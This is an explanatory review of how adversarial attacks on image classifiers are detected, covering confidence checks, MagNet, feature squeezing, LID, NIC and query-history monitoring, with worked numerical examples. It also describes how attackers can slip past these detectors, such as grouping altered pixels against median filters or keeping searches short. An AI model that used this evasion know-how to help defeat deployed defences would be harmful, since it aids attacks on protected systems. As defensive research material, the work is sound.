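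The attack of Engstrom and colleagues searches for a high loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the search favours neither high nor low confidence in a wrong answer. If the correct class has a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 however the remaining 0.99 is divided. With ten classes, the highest probability could be 0.11, if the other nine share the 0.99 equally, or 0.99, if one class gets all of it.

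A grid search also doesn't move gradually towards the decision boundary. Engstrom and colleagues' grid for CIFAR-10 has angles 2° apart and shifts 1.5 pixels apart, and the loss can change sharply between neighbouring points. If the attack keeps the combination of angle and shift with the highest loss, it will usually skip images that are only just misclassified.

The SFAD experiment probably applied the same rotation and shift to every image, which would move some images near a decision boundary and others well past it. This probably explains why confidence missed a larger share of the successful spatial attacks than of the threshold attacks.

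The failed attacks also support this. By the same calculation as before, confidence rejected 82% of the MNIST digits that the classifier still labelled correctly after a threshold attack. It rejected only about 56% after a spatial transformation, even though the transformation could rotate the digits by up to 60°. A failed threshold attack still lowers the probability of the correct class, but a fixed rotation may leave it high.

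### Choosing an angle by confidence

*Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) used tree-based models rather than neural networks, and tried to undo rotation by testing several angles and keeping the one with the highest confidence. This greatly improved accuracy on MNIST digits under extreme rotation, so an upright digit must often score higher than a badly rotated one. But it reduced accuracy on digits that were already upright, because a rotated version sometimes scored higher than the original. The paper suggests rotating an image only if the gain in confidence is large enough.

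A detector that rejects low-confidence inputs would miss rotated digits that score higher than the upright originals. Recording a convolutional network's confidence and label at every angle could show how often this happens.

The 2026 thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* reports that correcting for the effects of rotation also reduced overconfidence. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the thesis relies on histograms of confidence for right and wrong answers and doesn't compute a calibration error. In the same thesis, adversarial changes sharply reduced accuracy while confidence stayed high.

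### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier must divide all its probability among the classes it was trained on, even if the input belongs to none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their networks several kinds of unfamiliar input and reported AUROC, which here is the probability that a network is more confident on a normal test image than on an unfamiliar one.

| Network and unfamiliar input | Mean confidence | AUROC |
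|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten characters from Omniglot | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST, printed characters from notMNIST | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST, random Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |

The MNIST network was more confident about random noise than about digits it got wrong. When a printed character was paired with a real digit, the network was more confident about the printed character in about 15% of pairs. An image can therefore look nothing like the training set and still pass a confidence check, as some heavily rotated digits may.

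*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that overconfidence can also become more visible on corrupted or slightly altered images, because accuracy falls and confidence doesn't fall with it. On average, confidence is still a useful signal for unfamiliar images. Adversarial attacks are harder to detect because the attacker can search for images where that signal fails.

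### Why stronger attacks often have higher confidence

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, compared the confidence of 500 clean images with that of images from several white-box attacks. They defined confidence as the gap between the two highest logits. DDN, which changes images very slightly, left a small gap, while PGD, which changes them more, left a large one. They concluded that confidence rises with the strength of the perturbation.

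EAD, one of their own attacks, is a partial exception. It makes slight changes, but the classifier's confidence on its images isn't especially low, and it was among the hardest attacks to detect.

Chen and colleagues built a detector with two networks, one that checks the image for noise and one that checks a gradient computed from the classifier's confidence. Unlike SFAD, the detector is trained on adversarial examples. The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet with and without each network.

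| Parts used | DDN | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Confidence gradient only | 91.1% | 68.5% |
| Image only | 76.2% | 92.2% |

Removing the image network hardly affected detection of DDN, whose images had low confidence, but it greatly reduced detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack. A detector that used only the logits reached 75.8% on DDN and 60.6% on the Carlini–Wagner attack. Low confidence therefore helped detect slight attacks, but confidence alone was much less accurate than the full detector.

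A gradient attack can produce a large gap between class scores because it coordinates many small changes. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs, as on MNIST, and each input affects the gap with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If every input moves by 0.1 in the direction that favours the wrong class, the gap changes by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9. Starting from a tie, this gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.98. With random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the gap typically changes by only about 0.14. A black-box threshold attack coordinates its changes better than chance but less precisely than a gradient attack.

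Real networks are only partly linear. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained simple MNIST networks with different penalties on large weights and attacked them with FGSM. The penalty clearly affected the networks' confidence on attacked images, but its effect on accuracy was less clear. The paper therefore links linearity to confident errors without concluding that linearity causes the errors themselves.

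### Attacks that reverse the signal

Against PGD, the attacked network's confidence can be a worse detection signal than chance. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how well confidence separated clean images from attacked ones. The AUROC was 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023 at L-infinity limits of 2, 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. At the largest limit, confidence was higher on the attacked image in almost 98% of clean and attacked pairs.

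A score based on how consistently the network classifies slightly altered copies of an image did much better, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83. The paper didn't test stronger attacks designed to defeat that score.

An AUROC of 0.023 is still informative, since rejecting unusually high confidence instead would give an AUROC of 0.977. But that rule would accept most threshold and pixel attacks, which leave confidence low. A defender could reject both unusually high and unusually low confidence, but an attacker who knew this could aim for a level in between.

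The size of the change poorly explains why PGD produces higher confidence than the black-box attacks. On a 32 × 32 colour image, an L-infinity limit of 2 allows an L2 change of at most 111, while Kotyan and Vargas's one-pixel attacks had average L2 changes of 172 to 192. Yet PGD at that limit gave the attacked image higher confidence than a clean one in 63% of pairs, while one-pixel attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images averaged less than 61% confidence. The attack's objective and stopping rule seem to matter more than how much it changes the image.

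SFAD's confidence signal also doesn't consistently improve or worsen as the limit on perturbation size increases. Against PGD, it did better with larger limits on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it caught 71% of successful attacks at a limit of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale and only 47% at 0.4. PGD optimises only against the attacked classifier, so the fourth classifier can become less confident while the attacked one becomes more confident.

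### Aiming for high confidence

The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others. At zero, the attack's objective doesn't reward moving the image further past the decision boundary. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found low confidence at zero and higher confidence at higher values, though the increase was uneven. A common attack library sets the default to zero, so a detector tested with default settings may look much better than it would against an attacker who raises the setting.

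Attackers may be able to add the extra confidence without making the change to the image visible. *DNNShield* (2022) shows one image attacked at several levels. In the weakest version, the highest logit was 4.2 standard deviations above the mean logit. In a stronger version it was 12, which required a larger change that people still couldn't see. Pushing confidence beyond that made the distortion much larger.

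Aldahdooh and colleagues tested SFAD with a high-confidence version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, limited to changes of about 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The confidence signal caught only about 34% of the successful attacks, compared with 93% of the threshold attacks. (SFAD's overall figure is 40% in one version of the paper and 46% in another.)

SFAD may still have done better than a detector based on the attacked classifier's own confidence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's confidence detector caught only 0.5% of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that optimised for high confidence, although their attack and cut-off differed from those in the SFAD test. Using a second classifier probably helps until the attacker includes it in the search. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest choosing different layers for the detector if attackers aim for even higher confidence, but they didn't test this.

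Early confidence detectors have a long-known weakness. According to *AEGIS* (2026), they assume that attacks lower confidence, but adaptive attacks can keep it high.

### Training for low confidence under attack

A defender can train the classifier to give attacked images low confidence. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) does this by pushing the probabilities on attacked images towards a uniform distribution over the classes, or 0.1 each if there are ten. Attacks still usually changed the label, but confidence was low enough that a cut-off could reject the images.

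With ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, fewer attacks succeeded, but the network generally classified those that did with high confidence, so adding a confidence cut-off helped less. The attacks in that experiment used gradients, and one of them optimised for confidence. A black-box search that stops at the decision boundary might produce lower-confidence errors, even on an adversarially trained network. Measuring the confidence of successful threshold attacks on such a network would test this.

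## Detectors that use reconstruction, filtering, neighbours or query history

Some detectors work without a confidence cut-off or a selective score. MagNet measures how well a small network can rebuild the image, while feature squeezing compares the classifier's output on the image with its output on a simplified copy. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how an image's features lie among those of its nearest neighbours, and NIC (neural-network invariant checking) looks for unusual features at every layer. These four examine one image at a time, whereas query-history detectors look for the many similar images that an attacker submits during a search.

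In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the four single-image detectors on pixel and spatial attacks. The table gives detection rates for successful attacks only, with false positive rates in brackets.

| Detector | MNIST, spatial | CIFAR-10, spatial | MNIST, pixel | CIFAR-10, pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 1.6% (0.2%) | 2.3% (0.8%) | 74.5% (0.2%) | 0.9% (0.8%) |
| Feature squeezing | 77.5% (5.3%) | 22.5% (5.1%) | 100% (5.3%) | 67.2% (5.1%) |
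| LID | 93.8% (0.6%) | 94.2% (5.3%) | 68.7% (2.9%) | 86.9% (7.3%) |
| NIC | 99.8% (10.1%) | 48.8% (10.1%) | 99.9% (10.1%) | 54.4% (10.1%) |

LID is the only one of the four detectors trained on adversarial examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it separately for each attack, so its false positive rate varies by column.

The detectors are hard to compare because their false positive rates differ. On CIFAR-10, NIC caught more than twice as many spatial attacks as feature squeezing, but it also rejected twice as many clean images. The detection rate is between four and five times the false positive rate for both NIC and feature squeezing, three times for MagNet, and 18 times for LID.

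The spatial attack appears to be the same weak one as in the SFAD experiment, since the classifiers' accuracy under it is nearly identical. For the pixel attack, the review used only 1,000 images per dataset and doesn't state how many pixels could change. The attacker was unaware of the detector in every test. Other researchers have broken both MagNet and LID with attacks designed to defeat them.

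### Rebuilding the image

MagNet trains autoencoders to reproduce clean images. They should reproduce an attacker's noise less well, so the detector rejects an image if the rebuilt copy differs too much from the input. Aldahdooh and colleagues used two small autoencoders, each with its own cut-off, and measured the difference as the sum of absolute pixel differences (L1).

A simple blur can replace the autoencoder. It changes each greyscale value to the average of itself and its left and right neighbours. If the values rise steadily, as in 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, the blur leaves those away from the ends unchanged, because the average of 102, 104 and 106 is 104. The reconstruction error there is therefore zero.

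A pixel attack changes the middle value to 250. The blur now gives about 151, 153 and 155 for the three middle positions, so the errors are 49, 97 and 49. They add up to 195 but average only 0.19 per pixel over a 1,024-pixel image.

A threshold attack moves every value up or down by 8. If the directions are random, the average error is about 5.3 per pixel, 28 times the average when only one pixel is very wrong. Averaging over the whole image therefore makes one very wrong pixel look much less serious than faint noise everywhere.

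How well a detector rebuilds clean images affects whether it detects either change. Most of an MNIST image is black, which is easy to reproduce, so a few stray pixels can stand out. In photographs, the autoencoder also makes small errors on fine detail, which can hide the altered pixels. This probably explains why MagNet caught 74.5% of successful pixel attacks on MNIST but only 0.9% on CIFAR-10, about the rate at which it rejected clean images.

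Rotating an image adds very little reconstruction error for MagNet to detect. A steady brightness gradient is still steady after a 30° rotation, so the blur still reproduces it. Interpolation may even make the image smoother and easier to reconstruct. The black corners do add sharp edges, but the photographs used to train an autoencoder also contain many sharp edges. MagNet caught about 2% of successful spatial attacks on both datasets.

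Aldahdooh and colleagues set MagNet's cut-offs to reject 5% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST, but it rejected only 0.8% and 0.2% of the test images. Cut-offs that reject more images would catch more attacks, though the published figures don't show how many more.

The review left out the repair step that the complete MagNet system applies to accepted images before classifying them. This step removes small noise, which can restore the correct label even when the detector has missed the attack. The step shouldn't help much with rotation, because an accurate reconstruction of a rotated image is still rotated.

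### When rotated images look cleaner than clean ones

On Tiny ImageNet, MagNet rejected 0.9% of clean images but 0.3% of successful spatial attacks. Another detector in the review, based on natural scene statistics (NSS), had an even larger gap between the two rates. NSS describe how each pixel differs from the average of its surroundings, after adjusting for local contrast. The detector summarises these differences in 18 numbers, from which a classifier trained on clean images and PGD attacks determines whether to reject the image.

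On Tiny ImageNet, the NSS detector rejected 21.8% of clean images but only 0.06% of successful spatial attacks. The detector had learned to associate noisy statistics with attacks. Rotation smooths an image, so rotated images may have matched that pattern less than clean images did.

The pattern doesn't hold on SVHN, where the same type of detector caught 99.9% of spatial attacks and rejected only 0.5% of clean images. The rotation limit there was 60° instead of 30°, but the black corners left by rotation don't easily explain the difference, because a square turned by 60° leaves as much of the frame empty as one turned by 30°. A detector trained on noise can evidently be very good or very bad at catching rotation, depending on the dataset.

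### Removing a pixel with a median filter

One way to simplify an image for feature squeezing is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Take this 3 × 3 patch, in which an attacker has changed the centre from 83 to 255:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 82 | 84 |
| 81 | 255 | 85 |
| 82 | 84 | 86 |

The nine values, in order, are 80, 81, 82, 82, 84, 84, 85, 86 and 255. The middle one is 84, so the filter replaces the altered pixel with a value one step from the original. An average would have given 102 because the altered value would have raised it.

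Suppose the attacked image has probabilities of 0.43 for cat, 0.53 for dog and 0.04 for ship, and the filtered copy has 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The L1 distance between the two sets is 0.52 + 0.49 + 0.03 = 1.04, out of a possible 2. For a clean cat image, filtering might change the probabilities from 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, a distance of 0.04. A cut-off of 0.5 would separate the two images.

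The detector only checks whether filtering the image changes the classifier's output, so it doesn't need the correct label. The output changes when the wrong label depends on details that the filter removes.

An attacker who may alter several pixels can sometimes get past the median filter by placing them together. Five bright pixels in a 3 × 3 window form a majority, so the median is also bright. Aldahdooh and colleagues used a 2 × 2 filter, which is easier to defeat because two altered pixels already fill half the window. Feature squeezing still caught all the successful pixel attacks on MNIST and 67% of those on CIFAR-10. It takes the largest change across several kinds of simplified copy, so the median filter alone may not have caught all of these attacks.

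### Reducing the number of colours

Feature squeezing also reduces bit depth, the number of shades in the image. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give the formula in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*. For i bits, the method multiplies each value on the 0 to 1 scale by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result to a whole number and divides it by 2ⁱ − 1.

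The review used five bits for CIFAR-10, which leaves 32 shades about eight steps apart. Rounding to these shades can erase a threshold attack's change or make it larger. For example, values of 100 and 101 both become 98.7, so raising a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect. If the attacker raises it to 103 instead, it becomes 106.9, and a difference of 3 grows to 8.2. Whether the label changes back depends on the combined effect of thousands of such roundings.

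### Why filtering does not undo a rotation

A 3 × 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the median of values at most one pixel away. A 30° rotation can move the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 11 pixels, so the filter cannot undo the rotation. The filtered copy is still rotated and only slightly simplified. If the classifier gave the rotated digit "4" a probability of 0.96, it might give the copy 0.94, and the detector would measure almost no change.

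Feature squeezing catches a spatial attack only if squeezing the image substantially changes the classifier's wrong prediction. It caught 22.5% of the successful spatial attacks on CIFAR-10 but 77.5% on MNIST. Part of the reason may be the one-bit reduction on MNIST, which turns every pixel black or white. Interpolation can split a white line one pixel wide into two grey columns, and one-bit rounding can then erase both. MNIST strokes are usually wider, so they would become thinner or ragged instead of vanishing.

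The attack's limits probably mattered too, since the classifier may be less sure about MNIST digits turned by up to 60°. But SVHN had the same limit, and feature squeezing caught only 32.6% of spatial attacks there at the same false positive rate. Feature squeezing left SVHN images with 32 shades, so the lower detection rate fits the explanation based on one-bit rounding.

### Rotating the input as a test

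A detector can also produce the second copy by rotating the image. If an attacker has turned an image by 30°, turning it back might restore the correct label and reveal the attack. The angle is unknown, but the detector can try several.

Clean images can change label too. After one random rotation and shift, Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified about a third of the images it had previously classified correctly. A detector that rejects every image whose label changes would therefore reject about a third of clean images. The test is much more useful on a classifier that has learned to handle rotation, but that classifier is also harder to attack by rotating images.

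Liu and colleagues compared many such transformations, including blurring, adding noise, reducing the number of colours, rotating, shifting and resizing. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p × ln(p/q) over the classes, where p is the probability before the transformation and q the probability after it. The divergence is 1.08 for the cat and dog example above and less than 0.01 for the clean image.

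The AdvJudge paper found that no single transformation detected every kind of attack. Its detector, AdvJudge, feeds the disagreement scores from nine transformations into a small network that learns which combinations indicate an attack. The paper reports that AdvJudge did much better than any of the nine alone.

AdvJudge was trained on 1,440 clean ImageNet images and 480 adversarial examples from each of three white-box attacks, and tested on the same three attacks. None of these attacks rotated images or limited the number of altered pixels. The paper therefore supports combining transformations, but doesn't show which combination would catch a spatial attack.

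### Distances to the nearest neighbours

LID uses the distances between an image's features and their neighbours to estimate the local dimension, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius should take in about four times as many points on a flat sheet and about eight times as many in three dimensions.

If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

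LID = −k / [ln(r₁/r_k) + … + ln(r_k/r_k)]

Here are two invented images with four neighbours each:

| Image | Distances | Sum of logarithms | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −2.37 | 1.7 |
| Attacked | 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 | −0.32 | 12.5 |

The attacked image's four nearest neighbours are all far away and at nearly the same distance. Points that lie off to one side of the data often have this pattern, which gives a high LID. LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so doubling every distance would leave it unchanged. An image can therefore be far from all its neighbours and still have a normal LID.

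Aldahdooh and colleagues calculated LID scores using 20 neighbours on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. They trained a simple classifier to recognise attacks from these scores, using 70% of the test images and their attacked versions, and tested it on the other 30%. The training set also included images with random noise, which the detector had to accept as clean. For pixel attacks, the noisy images had as many randomly altered pixels as the attacked ones, so the detector couldn't rely only on odd pixels.

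The 94% detection rate for spatial attacks on both datasets is therefore for an attack the detector had already seen. That exposure may have helped especially with spatial attacks. If the software applied the same rotation and shift to the whole set, as it seems to have done in the SFAD experiment, the detector could have learned to recognise that particular transformation. An attacker who chose a different angle for each image might be harder to catch.

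Training a detector on the same attack it is tested on isn't enough by itself. The review also tested KD+BU, which combines the density of nearby training images with how much the network's output varies when parts of it are randomly switched off. KD+BU was trained in the same way as LID but caught only 47.9% of spatial attacks on MNIST and 44.2% on CIFAR-10, so LID scores do seem to contain useful information about rotated images.

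According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, KD+BU did badly because the classifiers were trained on transformed images and so had fairly low uncertainty on rotated ones. LID can still detect that an image's features are in an unusual position when the classifier's confidence is high.

LID did less well against pixel attacks, catching 68.7% on MNIST and 86.9% on CIFAR-10. For pixel attacks on Tiny ImageNet, its detection and false positive rates were both zero because it accepted every image. It had apparently not learned to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, perhaps because it had only about 700 attacked images to learn from in a dataset of 200 classes. For spatial attacks on Tiny ImageNet, it caught 74.1% but rejected 24.1% of clean images.

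A better test would train LID on one attack and measure detection on the others. It should also include rotated images that the classifier still labels correctly. The training set described in the review had no such images as examples to accept, so the detector may have learned to reject rotated images in general instead of only those the classifier gets wrong.

### Checking every layer

NIC learns how the network normally responds to clean images. It uses one set of models for the features of each layer and another for how each layer's output relates to the next layer's. A final model combines all their scores.

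The second set can detect unusual combinations of features that are common individually. In a hypothetical example, an attacked cat image produces typical cat features in layer 5 and typical dog features in layer 6, a sequence that clean images almost never produce. A detector that examined only layer 6 would miss the attack because the features there would look like those of an ordinary dog.

Each model is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the clean examples and treats anything outside it as abnormal. The setting ν limits the share of training examples outside the boundary. Aldahdooh and colleagues set ν to 0.1 for the final model, which explains the false positive rate of about 10%.

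NIC caught nearly all spatial and pixel attacks on MNIST but only about half on CIFAR-10. Aldahdooh and colleagues call it effective against black-box attacks and write that spatial transformations strongly disturb both sets of measurements it uses, but their own result of 48.8% on CIFAR-10 doesn't fit that description. They say they didn't tune NIC's models because the method takes so long to train, so a tuned version might catch more.

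Digits vary much less than photographs. A handwritten 7 is nearly always upright, so turning it by up to 60° takes it far outside the normal range. CIFAR-10 contains animals in many positions and aircraft banking at different angles, so the features a 30° rotation produces may already occur in clean images. On SVHN, which also contains digits and was tested with the 60° limit, NIC detected 94.4% of spatial attacks. It detected only 59.9% of pixel attacks there, so the high rate for rotation isn't just because SVHN is easy.

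NIC's results on Tiny ImageNet are suspiciously good. It detected 100% of successful attacks in all 21 white-box and black-box tests, while its detection rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 44% to 100%. The software may have scaled or stored clean and attacked images differently, and NIC may have detected that difference rather than the attacks. This could be tested by passing clean images through the attack software with a limit of zero and checking whether NIC rejects them too.

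For full-sized ImageNet pictures, the review cites earlier results with high false positive rates of 14.6% for NIC on a ResNet-50 and about 14.5% for LID. NIC also increased running time by up to 28%.

### Looking for one altered pixel

A simple detector for one-pixel changes compares each pixel with the median of its eight neighbours and uses the largest difference as the score. In the patch above, the median is 83, so the altered pixel has a score of 172. Using the maximum preserves this difference, which MagNet's average would almost hide.

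Real bright spots in photographs, such as a reflection in a cat's eye, can also score highly. A reflection with a value of 240 against surroundings of about 90 scores about 150. A cut-off of 160 would separate the two examples, but a pixel attack with a slightly weaker colour would go undetected. The much fainter changes in Su and colleagues' five-pixel attack would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary detail using this score.

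Another detector tests whether the label depends on a single pixel. It replaces each pixel in turn with the median of its neighbours and runs the classifier again. A CIFAR-10 image needs 1,024 runs. If replacing one pixel changes the label from "dog" to "cat", and the other 1,023 replacements don't, that pixel is suspicious. Clean images close to a decision boundary could still cause false alarms, and an attack that uses ten pixels may still work after any one of them is replaced.

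Erase and restore, one of the methods that Aldahdooh and colleagues review, removes some pixels and fills the gaps from their surroundings. A trained classifier then decides from the resulting confidence whether the image was attacked. If 10% of the pixels are removed at random from each of 20 copies, the chance that at least one copy loses a given altered pixel is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In the review, the method's average detection rate is 90% or more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but these results are for two white-box attacks that change many pixels, not for pixel attacks.

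The first two designs should be of little use against the other attacks. A threshold attack with th = 10 can change the difference between a pixel and its surroundings by at most 20, and rotation doesn't create isolated bright dots because interpolation only blends existing values.

### What to expect for threshold attacks

The review didn't test the threshold attack. Other attacks on CIFAR-10 give some idea of how the four detectors might do:

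| Attack | MagNet | Feature squeezing | LID | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity limit 8 | 0.7% | 29.3% | 53.0% | 43.6% |
| PGD, L-infinity limit 8 | 0.6% | 8.2% | 94.4% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.6% | 84.2% | 88.3% | 67.5% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity limit 32 to 80 | 94.0% | 17.8% | 85.8% | 61.9% |

HopSkipJump and Square Attack are black-box attacks. HopSkipJump uses only labels and is designed to stay close to the decision boundary. Square Attack changes coloured squares, here by much larger amounts than a threshold attack with th = 10.

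MagNet's detection rate depends mainly on the size of the noise. It caught 0.7% of FGSM attacks at a noise limit of 8, 3.1% at 16 and 100% at 32. It would therefore probably miss almost every threshold attack on CIFAR-10 with th = 10.

Feature squeezing seems to depend more on the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Filtering changed the classifier's output enough for detection on few PGD images, which lie well past the decision boundary, but on most HopSkipJump images, which lie close to it. Threshold attacks also tend to stop soon after crossing the boundary, so feature squeezing may catch many of them unless the attacker aims for high confidence.

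The results for LID and NIC vary too much between FGSM and PGD to support a prediction, even though both attacks had the same limit. LID also had the advantage of being trained on each attack.

The white-box attack JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) also changes only a few pixels, so its results can be compared with those of the pixel attack. On CIFAR-10, MagNet detected 0.5% of JSMA images, feature squeezing 78.2%, LID 82.3% and NIC 51.6%, all within 11 percentage points of their rates for the pixel attack. The number of pixels an attack changes may therefore affect detection by these methods more than whether it uses gradients.

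### Requiring a detector to catch every attack

Average detection rates can be misleading because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, use a stricter test. They run many attacks on each clean image, and the detector succeeds on that image only if it rejects every altered version that fools the classifier. The attacks include spatial transformations, Square Attack, HopSkipJump and several gradient attacks.

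Requiring a detector to catch every attack on an image can greatly change how good it looks. Suppose the pixel, spatial, Square and HopSkipJump attacks all fooled the classifier on every CIFAR-10 image. NIC's detection rates for the four attacks in the review average 58%, but it could catch all four on at most 48.8% of images, its rate for spatial attacks. If its misses were independent across attacks, it would catch all four on only 11%. MagNet catches 94% of Square attacks but could catch all four attacks on at most 0.6% of images, because it misses almost all HopSkipJump attacks.

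Granese and colleagues also propose a way to combine detectors. Each detector k gives a probability qₖ that the image is adversarial, and the combined probability q should be close to all of them, even the one it matches worst. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D and choose q to achieve

min over q of max over k of D(qₖ ‖ q)

For example, suppose a detector trained on rotation gives a probability of 0.9 and one trained on noise gives 0.2. The combined probability is 0.56, where the divergence between it and each detector's probability is the same, 0.28. If four more noise detectors also give 0.2, the ordinary average falls from 0.55 to 0.32, but the combined probability stays at 0.56. Adding detectors that all miss the same attack therefore doesn't override the one that catches it.

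The drawback of this protection is that the other detectors also can't outvote one that is often wrong about clean images. Granese and colleagues report that the combination did better than individual detectors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, even when it used simple detectors that individually did worse than the best ones. Combining existing detectors needs no further training, but it won't help if none of them responds to rotation.

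### Detecting the search instead of the image

A black-box attacker usually has to submit many versions of an image before finding one that fools the classifier. A query-history detector keeps a record of recent inputs, often as short codes that are similar for similar images. It compares each new input with the record and raises an alarm when too many earlier inputs nearly match it.

The searches described in earlier sections need very different numbers of queries:

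| Search | Queries per image |
|---|---|
| Threshold attack with CMA-ES, CIFAR-10 | Up to 39,200 |
| Original one-pixel attack, CIFAR-10 | 12,400 to 20,000 on average |
| Decision-based attacks | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| Spatial grid search | 775 |
| Best recent score-based attacks | A few dozen |
| Spatial attack, worst of ten random choices | 10 |

Evolutionary searches are easy to spot in a query history because their candidates are close together. Two candidates in a one-pixel attack differ at no more than two pixels, so their L2 distance is at most 625. Two candidates in a threshold attack with th = 10 differ by at most 20 at each colour value, so their distance is at most 1,109. If two unrelated CIFAR-10 images differ by an average of 80 at each colour value, their distance is at least 4,434. A detector that treated any distance below 1,200 as a match would match every pair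 of candidates from the same search without matching the unrelated images.

If the alarm goes off when an input matches 50 earlier ones, the one-pixel attack would trigger it with the 51st of its 400 initial random candidates, before the search had produced its first child. A threshold attack with batches of 28 would trigger it in the second batch. In both cases, the attacker would usually still need thousands more queries to finish.

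Spatial searches are harder to recognise. Moving a white square by one pixel in a 32 × 32 image produces an L2 distance of 2,498, more than twice the largest distance between two threshold candidates. A detector that compares pixels directly could fail to match two slightly shifted copies. Comparing features or using codes that tolerate movement would help, but two copies rotated 60° apart may still have quite different features or codes.

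A spatial search may also end before it triggers the alarm. Ten random transformations were enough to fool Engstrom and colleagues' classifier on about 78% of the CIFAR-10 images it had labelled correctly. A search that short would never trigger an alarm that needs 50 matches, and the fastest score-based attacks might not either.

Lowering the number to five would catch more short searches but also flag more ordinary users. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, and people often take several photographs of the same thing or upload the same file twice. The false positive rate therefore depends on how people use the service and can't be measured with a standard test set, in which nearly every image is different. A fair evaluation would use real traffic and report both whether the alarm goes off and how many queries an attacker can make before it does.

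Attackers who expect this kind of monitoring can sometimes evade it.
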